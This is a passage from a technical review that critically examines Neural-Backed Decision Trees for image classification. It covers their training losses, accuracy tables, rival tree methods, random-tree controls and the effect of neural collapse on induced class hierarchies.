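The sum above gives every node on an image's path the same weight, but the root counts for more over the whole training set. Every image passes through the root, while in a dataset with 100 equally common classes only 2% of the images belong to a given pair at the bottom. The root therefore receives fifty times as many training examples as the node that separates that pair, and has fifty times the weight in the total if the errors are of similar size.

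The rival method, hierarchical softmax, uses one cross-entropy loss for each node. Wan and colleagues call their version of it the hard tree supervision loss and write it as an average over the $N$ inner nodes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{cross-entropy at node } i$$

The formula doesn't specify how the loss is averaged over images. If each node's loss is the mean over the images that belong below it, a split between two breeds of dog counts as much as the split between animals and vehicles, and the claim about early splits is correct. If the loss is averaged image by image, the hard loss is the soft loss divided by $N$. Wan and colleagues gave the hard loss ten times the weight of the soft loss because that worked best. On CIFAR-10, where the tree has nine inner nodes, this would make the two losses nearly equal in scale, yet the accuracies still differed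 by 0.8 points, so scale alone does not seem to explain the result.

### Which version of the loss works best?

Wan and colleagues compared four ways of preparing a ResNet18, all with soft inference:

| Dataset | Network without tree | No extra loss | One loss per node | Tree supervision, constant weight | Tree supervision, growing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 93.97% | 94.76% | 94.82% |
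| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 74.09% | 74.92% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 45.51% | 61.12% | 62.74% | 64.23% |

Most of the recovered accuracy comes from training on the tree at all. One loss per node is enough to recover 12 of the 14 accuracy points lost on CIFAR-100 and nearly 16 of the 19 lost on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where there was little to recover, it slightly lowers accuracy.

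Wan and colleagues reject the earlier view that classifiers of this kind need hierarchical softmax, citing its deficit of about three points on TinyImageNet. That figure compares one loss per node with a tree supervision loss whose weight grows during training, so it reflects changes in both the loss and the weight schedule. With a constant weight, the tree supervision loss still does better, but by a smaller margin of 0.8 points on each CIFAR dataset and 1.6 on TinyImageNet.

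Letting the weight grow added 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on TinyImageNet. The 0.06-point difference on CIFAR-10 is too small to be meaningful, since Wan and colleagues report that accuracies moved by 0.1 to 0.2 points when they retrained their released models. The TinyImageNet figure is a little uncertain because their appendix gives 63.77% and their main text gives 64.23%.

Hard inference was more accurate after training with the soft loss than with the loss that has one term per node, at 74.29% against 73.23% on CIFAR-100 and 61.60% against 58.89% on TinyImageNet. The software's documentation calls this odd. The per-node loss does look designed for hard inference, which depends on getting each separate choice right. But the soft loss, written as a sum, trains exactly the choices that hard inference makes, so a network that does well on it should do well with both hard and soft inference.

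Retraining also narrows the accuracy gap between soft and hard inference. Before retraining, soft inference beat hard inference by 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.9 on TinyImageNet. After retraining with a constant weight, the gaps were 0.6 and 1.1 points. The appendix to the final version reports wider gaps of 2.8 and 2.2 points, but it probably compares networks trained in different ways, because its hard-inference figures are identical to those in the first version while its soft-inference figures come from the improved schedule. Choosing hard inference, which gives a single path that can be checked step by step, therefore sacrificed little accuracy on a ResNet18. With WideResNet on TinyImageNet, it sacrificed 2.3 points in the first version.

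### Rebuilding the tree during training

Training a network to completion before the final training can start takes a lot of compute. Wan and colleagues tried to avoid this by clustering the half-trained weights of the network they were already training, and in most runs they repeated the clustering at intervals. The table gives the epochs between which they rebuilt the hierarchy, and the accuracy of the resulting ResNet18 with and without its tree.

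| Rebuilding schedule | CIFAR-10, tree | CIFAR-10, no tree | CIFAR-100, tree | CIFAR-100, no tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 67–120, every 10 | 94.88% | 94.97% | 76.04% | 76.56% |
| Epochs 90–140, every 10 | 94.29% | 94.84% | 75.44% | 76.29% |
| Epochs 90–140, every 20 | 94.52% | 94.89% | 75.08% | 76.11% |
| Once, at epoch 120 | 94.52% | 94.92% | 74.97% | 75.88% |
| Ordinary training | – | 94.97% | – | 75.92% |

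Starting earliest gave the best results, and the resulting tree did slightly better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues conclude that it helps to build hierarchies early and often. The evidence for rebuilding often is weak, because between epochs 90 and 140, rebuilding every 10 epochs worked better than every 20 on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10.

They also write that these hierarchies "reliably improve" the original network. Used without the tree, the retrained network beat the ordinarily trained one in three of the eight results, all on CIFAR-100 and by at most 0.64 points. It tied in one and did slightly worse in the other four.

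On CIFAR-100, a tree built from a fully trained network reached 77.09% accuracy, compared with 76.04% for one built during training. On CIFAR-10 the two were level. At epoch 67, about a third of the way through the usual 200, the weights evidently had enough structure to build a usable tree. The trials do not show how much the tree changed each time it was rebuilt.

### The retrained network without its tree

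The NBDT adds no weights and changes no layers, so a user can take the wrapper off and let the last layer choose the highest logit as before. Wan and colleagues did this after training with the tree supervision loss and found that the plain network had become more accurate:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | With tree supervision loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 1.04 |
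| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 66.55% | 2.42 |
| WideResNet28x10, CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.87% | 0.78 |
| WideResNet28x10, TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 0.86 |

The gain appears in all four cases and is always larger than the variation between retrainings mentioned in the software's documentation, but its cause is less certain. The WideResNets were already trained before they received extra training with the tree, and Wan and colleagues report no control with the same extra training but no tree. The ResNet18 results avoid this problem because those networks were retrained from scratch. But a loss that rewards assigning some probability to a few wrong classes might help even if the classes were grouped at random, and the comparison includes no random hierarchy to rule this out.

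The gain also affects which network the tree should be compared with. Wan and colleagues compare the NBDT with a network that had only ordinary training, and on TinyImageNet the ResNet18 tree matches it, with 64.23% accuracy against 64.13%. The network trained with the tree supervision loss reaches 66.55% when it answers without the tree. Using the tree doesn't lower that network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but on TinyImageNet it lowers accuracy by 2.3 points with ResNet18 and 0.8 with WideResNet.

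## How accurate is the tree, and how much of that is owed to the hierarchy?

After retraining, Wan and colleagues' trees scored at most 0.63 percentage points below their networks, and several scored higher. The table gives the final test accuracies with soft inference.

| Dataset | Network type | Network | NBDT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28x10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | −0.07 |
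| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet28x10 | 82.09% | 82.97% | +0.88 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet28x10 | 67.65% | 67.72% | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | +1.17 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | +0.10 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-Small | 77.23% | 76.60% | −0.63 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.07 points is seven images, and retraining the same model can change its accuracy by more than that. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, the main text reports 64.23%, which would be a small gain, but the appendix reports 63.77%, which would be a loss of 0.36 points.

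The ImageNet result differs from the others in two ways. First, its baseline of 77.23% is the figure that EfficientNet's developers published, while Wan and colleagues trained their own network from scratch, so part of the gap may come from training and not from the tree. Second, the hierarchy came from a different network. According to Ecosyste.ms' *nbdt-pytorch-image-models*, a catalogue copy of the code for the ImageNet runs, it came from the weights of EfficientNet-B7, a much larger model, and the small network was then trained to use it. This is a reasonable way to build an accurate classifier, but the tree may not describe the small network.

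None of these figures measures how often the tree and the network make the same prediction. With these results, the WideResNet and its tree could disagree on up to 4.83% of CIFAR-10 images and 64.63% of TinyImageNet images.

### Was the tree 15 points better than its rivals?

Wan and colleagues also compared the NBDT with earlier methods that combine neural networks and trees. The most accurate of these on ImageNet was Network of Experts, a tree with only two levels, which reached 61.29%. The NBDT reached 76.60%, about 15 points higher, but it used an EfficientNet, a 2019 design, while Network of Experts used AlexNet, from 2012.

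| Method | Network type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Decision Network | not listed | 90.32% | 68.35% | – | – |
| Explainable Observer-Classifier | not listed | 93.12% | – | – | 60.77% |
| Adaptive Neural Trees | not listed | 93.28% | – | – | – |
| Deep Convolutional Decision Jungle | NiN | – | 69.0% | – | – |
| Network of Experts | ResNet56 | – | 76.24% | – | – |
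| Network of Experts | AlexNet | – | – | – | 61.29% |
| Deep Neural Decision Forest | ResNet18 | 94.32% | 67.18% | 44.56% | – |
| NBDT | ResNet18 | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% | 61.26% |
| NBDT | WideResNet28x10 | 97.55% | 82.97% | 67.72% | – |
| NBDT | EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-Small | – | – | – | 76.60% |

With ResNet18, the NBDT scored 61.26% on ImageNet, 0.03 points below Network of Experts. The 15-point lead disappears with this weaker backbone, even though ResNet18 is newer and stronger than AlexNet, so the lead mostly reflects seven years of progress in image networks. That doesn't make the NBDT the worse method, since it gives a much longer path to inspect than a two-level tree does.

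The same problem affects CIFAR-100, where the NBDT leads Network of Experts by 6.7 points with WideResNet but by only 0.9 with ResNet18. In the paper's first version, before the improved training schedule, the ResNet18 tree scored 74.92%, below Network of Experts.

The Deep Neural Decision Forest allows a fairer comparison, because Wan and colleagues rebuilt it on ResNet18. With the same backbone, the NBDT leads it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 19.7 on TinyImageNet, even though the forest combines many trees and is harder to read. These margins call for some caution, because the original forest matched the ImageNet networks of its day, while the rebuilt one is 19.6 points less accurate than a plain ResNet18 on TinyImageNet. Either the forest adapts badly to newer networks, or the rebuilt version needed more tuning.

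For most of these methods, accuracy lost relative to the method's own backbone would be a better measure than raw accuracy. The NBDT does very well on that measure, and this result is more informative than its lead over rivals.

### Does the induced hierarchy beat other trees?

The tree loses little accuracy, and Wan and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy is the reason by comparing four kinds of tree on ResNet18: the induced hierarchy, a tree taken from WordNet, a tree grown by information gain, and one grown by the program OC1. Information gain is a standard rule for growing decision trees that picks, at each node, the test that leaves the labels on either side least mixed. Both tree-growing methods used the backbone's features instead of pixels. Wan and colleagues report that the induced hierarchy was the most accurate of the four.

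The comparison mixes the effect of the hierarchy with the effect of training. The information-gain tree is a classic decision tree run on features the network had already learned, and OC1 also fits its splits to fixed features. The induced tree, however, uses a network retrained to suit it. That retraining added about 15 points on CIFAR-100, so a lead of up to that size over a tree without it could come from the retraining rather than the hierarchy.

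An experiment in the paper's first version is easier to interpret because it treated the WordNet tree and the induced tree the same way. Both used a smaller network called ResNet10, one loss per node at the same weight, and hard inference.

| Dataset | Network | WordNet tree | Induced tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.61% | 93.65% | 93.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.36% | 71.79% | 71.70% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.01% | 52.33% | 56.50% |

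Trees built from WordNet and from the induced hierarchy are almost equally accurate on the two CIFAR datasets, with WordNet slightly ahead on both. This counts against using accuracy as support for the induced hierarchy, since WordNet was built without any information from the network. *HCL-FF* later also found almost no difference between the two sources of hierarchy on CIFAR-100.

On TinyImageNet, the induced tree beats the WordNet tree by 4.17 points. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between conceptual and visual similarity, using a bird and an airplane as their example. They may well be right, but the trees also differ in shape, since the induced tree always splits in two while a WordNet node can have many children. An experiment would need to hold the shape fixed to isolate the effect of the grouping.

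The strength of the training signal mattered more than the choice between these trees. In the same version of the paper, Wan and colleagues varied the weight of the per-node loss while keeping a ResNet18 and hard inference:

| Weight of the loss | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.50% | 94.06% | 93.94% | 92.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.84% | 69.49% | 73.23% | 72.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 43.05% | 58.25% | 56.25% | 58.89% |

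On TinyImageNet, changing the weight moved accuracy by almost 16 points, four times the gap between the WordNet and induced trees. Accuracy also rose, fell and rose again as the weight increased. If that reflects chance differences between runs, a four-point gap from one run of each tree suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

High accuracy didn't require a sensible-looking tree either. Wan and colleagues show a ResNet10's CIFAR-10 hierarchy that groups frog, cat and airplane, yet the induced tree for a ResNet10 lost only 0.29 points in the experiment above.

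### Why a random tree is the missing control

Testing a random tree could show how much a bad grouping would lower accuracy, which comparing WordNet with the induced hierarchy cannot do because both put many similar classes together.

Wan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect some loss of accuracy. When a group contains classes with very different weight vectors, the average of those vectors can be far from all of them, and images may be closer to the wrong group's average. The four class weight vectors from the clustering example, at 10, 30, 100 and 140 degrees, illustrate this. Suppose each class has one image whose feature vector has length one and points in the same direction as the class's weight vector. The ordinary network classifies all four images correctly. The table gives their scores at the roots of two trees, the induced tree and one that pairs cat with truck and dog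 with car.

| Image | Induced tree: correct group | Induced tree: other group | Mixed tree: correct group | Mixed tree: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.970 | −0.321 | 0.179 | 0.470 |
| dog | 0.970 | 0.000 | 0.671 | 0.299 |
| car | 0.883 | 0.171 | 0.671 | 0.383 |
| truck | 0.883 | −0.492 | 0.179 | 0.212 |

The induced tree sends all four images down the correct branch. The mixed tree sends cat and truck down the wrong branch, even though these images are perfect examples of their classes. The only other pairing, cat with car and dog with truck, misroutes dog and car.

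But these are the scores before retraining. The tree supervision loss would push the network to give cat and truck similar scores, and nobody can tell from the geometry how much accuracy that would recover. Wan and colleagues' software can generate random hierarchies, but they report no accuracy for an NBDT trained with one.

A good version of the experiment would keep the shape of the induced tree and shuffle the classes among its leaves, because depth and group size affect the averages regardless of which classes are grouped together. It would use several shuffles and retrain a network for each, with the same loss, schedule and number of epochs. If the shuffled trees also reached about 77% on CIFAR-100, the retraining would explain the tree's accuracy and the grouping would hardly matter. If they fell well short, the grouping would explain part of the accuracy. The same runs would show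 whether the retrained network still gains as much without its tree when the classes grouped together aren't similar.

### Concept Flow Models: a later test with random trees

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) compares random trees with trees built from weights. Its classifier is related to the NBDT but has a different purpose, and understanding the results requires knowing how it works.

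It belongs to the family of concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of concepts that people can describe, such as "pointed ears", and compute the class from those scores alone. A long enough list preserves almost everything in the feature vector, so the model can classify well even if the concepts are meaningless. Wang and Paschke demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with phrases made of random dictionary words. A model with a single list of 64 such phrases reached 89.78% accuracy, and one with 512 reached 92.63%. An ordinary linear classifier on the same features reached 94.59%.

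To fix this, they arrange the classes in a tree and give each inner node its own short list.

1. Run the training images through CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and average the resulting 512-number vectors for each class.
2. Cluster these averages with Ward linkage, then remove the inner nodes whose merges covered the shortest distances. In the main experiments this leaves exactly four inner nodes, so a node can have many children.
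3. Ask a language model for concepts that describe each class. For each inner node, use a regression that sets most weights to zero to select the most useful ones. The whole tree gets 60 concepts on CIFAR-10 and two per class on the other datasets in the main comparison.
4. Train the weights that turn concept scores into branch probabilities at each node. The class probability is the product along the path, as in an NBDT's soft inference, multiplied by a learned correction for each class. CLIP itself does not change.

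On CIFAR-10, this model reached 91.59% accuracy with about 7 concepts per class. LaBo, a concept model without a tree, reached 90.93% with about 58. When Wang and Paschke replaced the concepts with random phrases, the tree model fell to 76.46%, while a model without a tree reached 89.20%. The meaning of the concepts therefore matters more when the model uses a tree. On ImageNet, with five inner nodes and 1,000 concepts, the tree model scored 72.88%, compared with 73.03% for the linear classifier.

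Wang and Paschke built two more trees to find out whether the source of the tree matters. They built the first with the NBDT procedure, training a linear classifier on CLIP's features and clustering the rows of its weight matrix, and the second by clustering random vectors. They used five datasets, including UCF101 (still frames of 101 human actions) and CUB-200 (200 bird species).

| Source of the tree | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF101 | CUB-200 | TinyImageNet |
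|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 90.82% | 69.97% | 81.53% | 60.44% | 60.35% |
| Classifier weights | 91.00% | 71.13% | 82.28% | 66.24% | 70.84% |
| Average image features | 92.26% | 72.16% | 85.44% | 65.79% | 71.24% |

The random tree came last on every dataset, so grouping similar classes helped this model, though the gain varied a lot. The weight-based tree beat the random one by 10.5 points on TinyImageNet and 5.8 on CUB-200, but by only 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on UCF101. On CIFAR-10 it led by 0.18 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.38 that Wang and Paschke report for their model over three runs. They do not report how much accuracy varies from one random tree to another.

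On four of the five datasets, the tree built from average image features was more accurate than the one built from the last layer's weights. So those weights aren't clearly the best source of a hierarchy, even when accuracy is the only goal.

### How far does this carry over to NBDTs?

The closest match to an NBDT in Wang and Paschke's experiments is a version that drops the concepts and lets each node use the whole feature vector. It lost very little accuracy compared with the linear classifier:

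| Model | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 94.75% | 94.52% | 72.40% |
| Tree without concepts | 94.67% | 93.73% | 72.14% |
| Tree with concepts | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

This agrees with the main NBDT result that a tree can be nearly as accurate as the classifier it replaces. It also shows that most of the accuracy lost by the full model comes from the limited number of concepts. But Wang and Paschke report results for the random tree only for the model with concepts, and the shortage of concepts may be why a bad tree hurts accuracy so much. A node separating a mixture of birds and trucks from a mixture of frogs and ships needs many concepts, while a node separating animals from vehicles may need only a few.

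Another of their experiments shows how much a tree's accuracy can depend on the supply of concepts. They gave the model 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of inner nodes that had to share them. Accuracy was 88.41% with one node, 71.86% with four, and 54.05% with the nine nodes of a full binary tree. An NBDT doesn't have this shortage because all its nodes use the full feature vector.

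The experiment also kept CLIP's backbone frozen, so it measures how well each tree suits features that already exist. An NBDT's backbone can change to suit its tree, so a random tree should reduce accuracy less than it did here. But while a node in a Concept Flow Model learns its own weights, an NBDT's nodes have to use averages of class weight vectors, which could make a random tree reduce accuracy more. The experiment's trees are also much smaller, with four inner nodes against 99 for an NBDT on CIFAR-100 and 199 on TinyImageNet.

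Some of these differences would make grouping matter more in NBDTs and others less, so the 2026 results don't give a reliable estimate of its effect there. They do make it likely that grouping sometimes matters, and suggest that CIFAR-10 is a poor dataset for detecting its effect.

### What can accuracy say about a hierarchy?

Accuracy before retraining measures how well a tree fits the network's existing weights when each group's score is an average. Even if a tree does badly, the network might still use the tree's groups in a way that averaging doesn't capture.

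Accuracy after retraining measures how well a network can learn to work with a tree, and in principle it can learn to work with any tree. Take the mixed tree that pairs cat with truck and dog with car, and suppose training produces these class weight vectors:

| Class | Cat and truck against dog and car | Cat against truck | Dog against car |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| truck | 1 | −1 | 0 |
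| dog | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| car | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose also that the backbone learns to output the vector of the correct class for each image. A picture of a cat then gets logits of 2 for cat, 0 for truck, and −1 each for dog and car. At the root, the group with cat and truck scores 1 and the other group scores −1. The ordinary last layer and the tree both predict cat, and both also classify the other three classes correctly. The same construction works for every binary tree if each vector has one number per inner node, so vectors of 99 numbers are enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

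Real training may not find such a solution, and it probably finds one more easily when the tree groups images that already look alike. Accuracy after retraining can therefore be evidence that one tree is easier to learn than another, if both were trained the same way, but it cannot show that the original network used the tree. In the example, clustering the new weights would even pair cat with truck and dog with car, because retraining created those pairs.

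## Do the trained weights contain one definite hierarchy?

Retraining can make a network's weights fit almost any tree, but the induced hierarchy comes from an ordinary network trained without one. It could therefore show how that network learned to arrange its classes. That would require the weights to fit one tree clearly better than the alternatives. A second network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, should also give much the same tree.

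### Two networks, two trees

Wan and colleagues compared the trees of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The tree from a WideResNet28x10 with 97.62% accuracy puts all the animals on one side of the root and all the vehicles on the other. The tree from a ResNet10 with 93.64% accuracy puts frog, cat and airplane in one group. They attribute the difference to accuracy because they believe more accurate networks have "more visually-sound weight spaces". They also warn that the tree of an inaccurate network gives no insight into the decisions of an accurate one.

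This explanation may be right, but one tree from each of two networks is too little evidence to show it. The networks differ in depth, width and random starting weights as well as in accuracy, and any of these differences could have changed the frog's place in the tree. Two ResNet10s trained from different starting weights might also place the frog differently. Testing the explanation would take many networks of each kind.

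### A tree built from a network's mistakes

Kang and Lin ignore the weights and look at which classes a network mixes up. Their method has four steps.

1. For each pair of classes $i$ and $j$, find the share $M_{ij}$ of test images of class $i$ that the network labels as class $j$.
2. Average the two directions to get a similarity, $S_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}(M_{ij} + M_{ji})$.
3. Merge two classes if their similarity is above zero and within a margin of the highest similarity that either has with any other class. The margin is a fixed fraction $r$, often 10%, of the highest similarity in the whole table.
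4. Treat each new group as a class, average its members' similarities to the other groups, and repeat until one group remains. Any groups that the network never confuses with each other meet at the root.

Kang and Lin illustrate this with six classes, here lettered A to F:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A and B | 11.0% |
| A and F | 10.5% |
| D and E | 8.0% |
| C and D | 7.5% |
| C and E | 7.5% |
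| B with each of C, D and E | 0.5% |
| All other pairs | 0% |

The margin is 10% of 11.0%, or 1.1 percentage points. All three pairs among C, D and E qualify, so these classes form a single group with three branches. A qualifies with both B and F, but the classifier never confuses B with F, so A, B and F do not merge in a single step. If each class may appear only once, A joins B. F joins that pair next, with an average similarity of 5.25% to it, and the two large groups meet at the root. If classes may repeat, A goes into one group with B and another with F.

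A's place in the first tree depends on a difference of half a percentage point, which is ten mistakes with CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class.

### Do weights and mistakes give the same tree?

Kang and Lin applied their method to a ResNet10 and a WideResNet28 on CIFAR-10, which lets the two kinds of tree be compared:

| Network | Tree from weights | Tree from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet10 | Frog, cat and airplane in one group | Animals apart from vehicles, frog merged with bird |
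| WideResNet28 | Animals apart from vehicles, frog merged with bird | Much the same, but frog well apart from the other chordates |

The two trees built from mistakes and a tree that Kang and Lin took from WordNet agree on all ten classes except bird and frog. Kang and Lin were also surprised to find that their tree for the ResNet10 was identical to the weight-based tree for the WideResNet, even though the ResNet10 is less accurate and they had not looked inside it.

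This match suggests that much of the hierarchy comes from the images, since different networks and methods can recover it. It doesn't show that a network's weights reveal how that network treats its classes. Showing that would require the two trees of a single network to match, but they differ for both networks.

The ResNet10 result also weakens the explanation by Wan and colleagues. ResNet10's mistakes are about as orderly as the WideResNet's, so the weaker network does treat similar classes alike, but clustering its weights did not reveal this. That can happen because confusion between two classes depends only partly on the distance between their weight vectors. The network confuses two classes when images of one have feature vectors near the border with the other, which can happen even if the weight vectors are far apart.

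A network's mistakes do not determine a unique tree either. Kang and Lin tried several values of $r$ on the WideResNet and found that larger values gave shallower, wider trees. They also applied a 2018 method by Cavalin and Oliveira to the ResNet10's mistakes, and found the resulting tree hard to justify. The method treats two classes as close if the network distributes its answers similarly for both. Much of the measured distance depends on how often the network gets each class right, so two classes that it recognises badly can seem close even if it rarely confuses them with each other.

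A more accurate network also makes fewer mistakes from which to build a tree. The WideResNet made about 239 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, or roughly five for each of the 45 pairs of classes. The ResNet10 made 636, or about 14 per pair. A few unusual images could therefore move a class in the WideResNet's tree.

The method works on any classifier. For a model that predicts people's native language from their spoken English, it grouped Hindi with Telugu and put Chinese, Japanese and Korean on a branch of their own. For a model that identifies the language of a text, it separated English and German from French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian.

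### Does either tree give better accuracy?

Kang and Lin then replaced the induced hierarchy with their own tree and fine-tuned the networks with the tree supervision loss. They took the figures for the induced hierarchy from Wan and colleagues, who had not reported comparable results for ResNet10.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary network | Induced hierarchy | Tree from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
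| ResNet10, CIFAR-10 | 93.64% | – | 93.78% |
| ResNet10, CIFAR-100 | 73.66% | – | 73.74% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.74% | 94.82% | 95.03% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 76.16% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.71% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.97% | 83.22% |

The four direct comparisons give no good reason to prefer either tree. The tree built from mistakes is ahead in three of them, but by no more than 0.25 points, which is close to the variation between retrainings. The induced hierarchy leads by 0.93 points in the fourth. Training also differed, since Wan and colleagues trained their ResNet18 from scratch. The baselines differ slightly too, with Kang and Lin listing 94.74% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Wan and colleagues reporting 94.97%.

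### What neural collapse does to the class vectors

Long training may remove the differences between classes that clustering relies on. Training usually continues after a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan and colleagues studied this late phase in three families of networks on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

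- The feature vectors of training images from the same class converge on their average.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all images, become equally long and equally far apart.
- Each class weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class's average.
- The network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the image's feature vector.

Equal spacing limits how far apart the vectors can be. Suppose ten vectors of length one all have the same cosine $c$ with each other. Their sum has a squared length of $10 + 90c$, which cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/9$. Papyan and colleagues found that the cosines between class weight vectors approach this limit, which is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes.

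At the limit, the squared distance between any two of the ten scaled vectors is

$$2 - 2\left(-\tfrac{1}{9}\right) = \tfrac{20}{9} \approx 2.22$$

This is the equal-distance case described earlier. Every Ward merge increases the within-cluster sum of squares by the same amount, here about 1.11, so all the binary trees over the ten classes are tied. The weights give no reason to pair cat with dog rather than with truck.

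Papyan and colleagues point out that a fully symmetric network is also no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. If its mistakes were spread equally over all pairs, Kang and Lin's flat tree would show the lack of structure, while the induced hierarchy would still have nine named splits.

### Why any tree would then give the right answer

Full collapse would also make the choice of tree irrelevant to accuracy on the training images. An image's feature vector would match its class's average, so the correct class would get a high logit $a$ and all the wrong classes the same lower logit $b$. A group of $n$ classes that includes the correct one would score

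$$\frac{a + (n-1)b}{n} = b + \frac{a-b}{n}$$

while any group without the correct class would score $b$. The group with the correct class always scores higher, so hard inference reaches the right answer on every possible tree. This holds even for a tree that pairs frog with truck.

Soft inference also needs a large enough gap between $a$ and $b$. A tree can split off one class at a time, with the correct class at the very bottom. With a gap of 8, the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.7%, but this tree gives it only 20.9% and gives 29.1% to the class that splits off at the root. With a gap of 10, soft inference picks the correct class on every binary tree over ten classes.

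Equal wrong logits would thus produce perfect prediction agreement without any meaningful hierarchy. Nearly equal wrong logits may explain why the induced tree lowered an ordinary ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about half a point, before any retraining. If so, a random tree might have done almost as well, which is another reason to run a random-tree control. The effect should be weaker with 100 classes, because the correct class counts for less in the average of a large group.

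### How far does collapse go in practice?

Real networks approach collapse without fully reaching it. Papyan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs without the usual random changes to the training images (data augmentation). Wan and colleagues trained their ResNet18 for 200 epochs. They don't report the cosines between their class weight vectors or the merge distances, so we can't tell from their results how close their trees were to a tie.

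Ordinary training can also keep reducing its loss without collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that shrinking the last layer's weights while enlarging the features leaves every logit unchanged. If weight decay penalises only the classifier's weights, this lowers the penalty while the class vectors stay unevenly spaced.

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tracked the cosines between their class weight vectors. At first, the vectors of the most similar classes moved closer together. Their similarity peaked at about epoch 15 in convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, and at about epoch 40 in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The vectors then moved towards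 right angles with each other before settling. During the first phase, similarities between the weights also came to match WordNet's much better. A tree built at epoch 15 could therefore differ from one built at epoch 400.

The features change in a similar way during training. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) compared the distances between classes in a ResNet-50's features with their distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then fell. According to the paper, information about how classes are related disappears from the features in this last phase.

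The network also learned broad categories early in training. Malashin and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes into animals, artifacts and everything else, and tracked how often the network's answer fell in the right category. The network took six epochs to reach 95% of its best score, compared with 64 epochs when the classes were divided into three random groups of the same sizes.

These findings suggest that a more accurate network does not always have a more sensible tree, because accuracy can keep rising late in training while the relations between classes fade. The late weights were still useful to Wan and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 tree was about one point more accurate when built from a fully trained network than from half-trained weights. But a tree can classify well without being the clearest record of which classes the network treats as similar.

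### Structure that survives in the features

The main reply to the collapse argument is that the small differences left after collapse may still carry information. To test this, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels until its features showed neural collapse into five groups.

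Within each group, they compressed the feature vectors to two dimensions and used a clustering program to divide them in two without the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting labels. With the best possible matching of clusters to class names, the classifier was right on about 93% of the original test set, nearly as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten original labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

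This result concerns features rather than weights. A network with five labels has only five class weight vectors, so clustering them cannot separate airplane from dog. The backbone kept this distinction, but the last layer did not use it. The NBDT procedure misses it because it clusters only the last layer's weights.

The experiment also shows only that the backbone separated unlike classes, not that it put dogs near cats. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in another trial. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses and looked at which of the original classes remained distinct in the features. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When they merged classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. Similarity between classes therefore affected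 the features even though the labels carried no information about it.

If the same holds for weights, real similarities, not just noise, could break the near-ties in a tree. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in the older VGG, and found that it depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

### Which network, and which layer?

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied the effect of architecture more systematically. They trained networks on broad ImageNet categories, then clustered the features of images within each category to see whether the clusters matched the narrower classes the labels left out. As in the NBDT procedure, they scaled vectors to length one and used Ward linkage, but they clustered image features instead of class weight vectors.

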